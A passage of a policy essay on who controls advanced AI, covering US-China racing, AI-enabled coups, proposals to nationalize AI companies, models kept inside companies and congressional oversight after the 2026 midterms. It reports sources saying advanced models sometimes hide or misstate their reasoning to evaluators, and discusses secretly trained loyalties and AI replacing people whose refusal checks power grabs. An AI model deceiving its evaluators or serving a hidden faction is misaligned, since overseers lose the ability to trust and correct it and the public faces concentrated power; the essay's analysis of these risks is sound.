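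Some researchers conclude that the United States and China face a trust problem. Each would prefer restraint if it were confident that the other was also holding back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. Methods of verification could therefore change the outcome. This depends on both governments taking the danger seriously, because a government that thinks it could control superintelligence may prefer to race even if the other stops.

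Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains the domestic danger. Anyone trying to seize power has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who might refuse, but AI systems could replace them. Leaders could openly deploy systems that obey only them, or someone could secretly train loyalty to a small group into models that others trust. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI abilities such as planning and hacking. Merging AI projects into one makes exclusive access more likely, because no competitor would have comparable abilities.

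Aschenbrenner thought private control would be worse. He trusted the courts, the Constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders more than he trusted company boards. He also warned that a chief executive might overthrow the government without help from the staff, because AI would have replaced most of them. But the same risk applies to a president, because AI that can do the work of a company's engineers may also be able to do the work of the officers whose refusal is supposed to protect the country. Aschenbrenner's case for public control therefore needs safeguards that don't depend on large numbers of people.

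He suggested involving Congress and having the Senate confirm the project's key officials. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes other safeguards, including a board with binding authority, rules for pausing and protection for dissenters. By July 2026, according to Axios, the AI Futures Project was recommending delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries. This was quite different from the merger in its scenario, which it had never endorsed.

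### Should the government take the companies over?

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take AI companies without compensation. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and calls its ownership a question of sovereignty that the public must win. He rejects France's approach in the 1980s, when the government paid heavily for the industries it nationalized, and suggests using the Defense Production Act to take the companies. Neither the Act nor the Constitution allows seizure without payment, so his plan would need much more than a presidential order.

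Ackerman also attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model's release if it risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He calls this permission to harm up to 50 people. That reading is harsh, since a threshold for blocking a product doesn't normally make smaller harms legal. But he is right that a high threshold would leave many dangerous decisions to the company.

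Ackerman's stronger point is that the public can't see inside the companies and has to guess whether their warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors. Public ownership wouldn't necessarily solve this, because a government that owned the companies could classify their work. Ackerman himself worries that the industry is embedding itself in the security state. He would need to add rules about who could inspect the models and report on them.

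Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, opposes both outright government ownership and what he calls soft nationalization, in which he includes government shareholdings. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, whereas officials who co-owned AI companies would have to pick which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad-based taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

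This is a good argument against letting officials choose products. It is less convincing for the most dangerous models, because competition rewards companies for pleasing their customers, and the people a model endangers may not be customers. General rules could protect those people without public ownership, but only if the agency enforcing the rules could see what the companies had built.

### Models kept inside the company

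Companies may increasingly build models that they never sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes debates about this inside both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. According to these sources, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe that anyone can release them safely. Some want to reserve future models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones.

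The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it, which would fool evaluators who relied on reading it. The sources are anonymous, and some may have wanted to influence the debate, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed the report in the replies Mills published. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

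Mills reported that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased version of Claude. A company could therefore earn money from discoveries, or from narrower products built with its best model, without offering the model itself to anyone.

A company that uses a model only internally keeps nearly all six decision rights unless a contract or law requires otherwise. The government's voluntary review may also miss a model with no release date. *AI 2027* describes a similar gap. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the company, so British officials learn nothing about its strongest models.

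Withholding a model can protect the public from criminals, but it can also increase the power of the few people who have access. In the scenario, those people are OpenBrain's inner circle, a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies. If a real company showed its best model only to the White House, it would create the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. Requiring companies to report models based on their capabilities, whether or not they plan to sell them, would close part of the gap. It would help more if the reports also went to someone outside the executive branch.

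### When the company and the president agree

Many of the limits on state power in 2026 worked because a company resisted, as Anthropic did. They might not work if a company cooperated, for example by agreeing to a White House request to use an unreleased model to search commercial data for compromising facts about the president's critics.

The company won't sue. The critics could, but they would first have to discover the search and then convince a judge that it had harmed them. Competitors wouldn't know about it, or might belong to the same merged project. The voluntary review system would help little, because its officials work for the president, and the board committees set up under the September accord work for the company.

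Employees might still object. In *AI 2027*, a leak reveals the danger to the public. But an engineer with a clearance could go to prison for telling a newspaper about classified work. Congress could give her a lawful alternative, as it has for the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories. Even then, she could object only if she knew what was happening, and AI could do the whole search without her knowledge.

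The developer could train its models to refuse such requests, but the people who control the training could remove the refusal. The Oversight Committee in the *AI 2027* scenario tries to prevent this by requiring all its members to approve changes to the models' rules and letting each member read the logs of what the others ask the models to do. These measures protect the five to ten executives and five to ten officials from each other, but they don't protect the public if all the members agree. *AI 2027* describes the result as giving them power over the fate of humanity.

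The checks most likely to survive are those that neither partner can disable. Courts remain independent but need a plaintiff who knows what happened, and the press needs a source. Congress can demand documents and testimony without a plaintiff or a source, so who controls Congress becomes unusually important.

### What the new Congress could change

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress on January 3, 2027, which gives them the power to issue subpoenas, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. They can investigate without the president's signature. The incoming speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, has already promised a wide-ranging investigation into the chip maker Nvidia and Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department, which also issued the June order against Anthropic.

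A congressional committee would probably learn more about internal models from the companies than from the White House. A president can claim executive privilege, and if an official ignores a subpoena, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. A company has no such privilege of its own, and its investors dislike public fights with Congress. It could still point out that some records are classified, and committee members without technical staff might not know what to request.

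New laws will be harder to pass. Democrats are planning many bills on AI systems and data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). But Trump can veto them, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, and the Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is possible but doesn't expect the patchwork of AI rules to end.

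The new majority will have more leverage where the president needs its vote. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists spending negotiations and the power to block nominees among the majority's tools. Congress could refuse to pay for military use of any model whose developer hasn't reported its internal systems to the intelligence committees. Trump could veto the spending bill, but he would risk losing the rest of the funding in it. Congress has similar leverage each time the Defense Production Act comes up for renewal.

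Conditions on federal spending would work best on a company that sells to the government. A developer that used its strongest model only internally and took no federal money could ignore them, and Congress would have to rely on subpoenas until it could pass a law.
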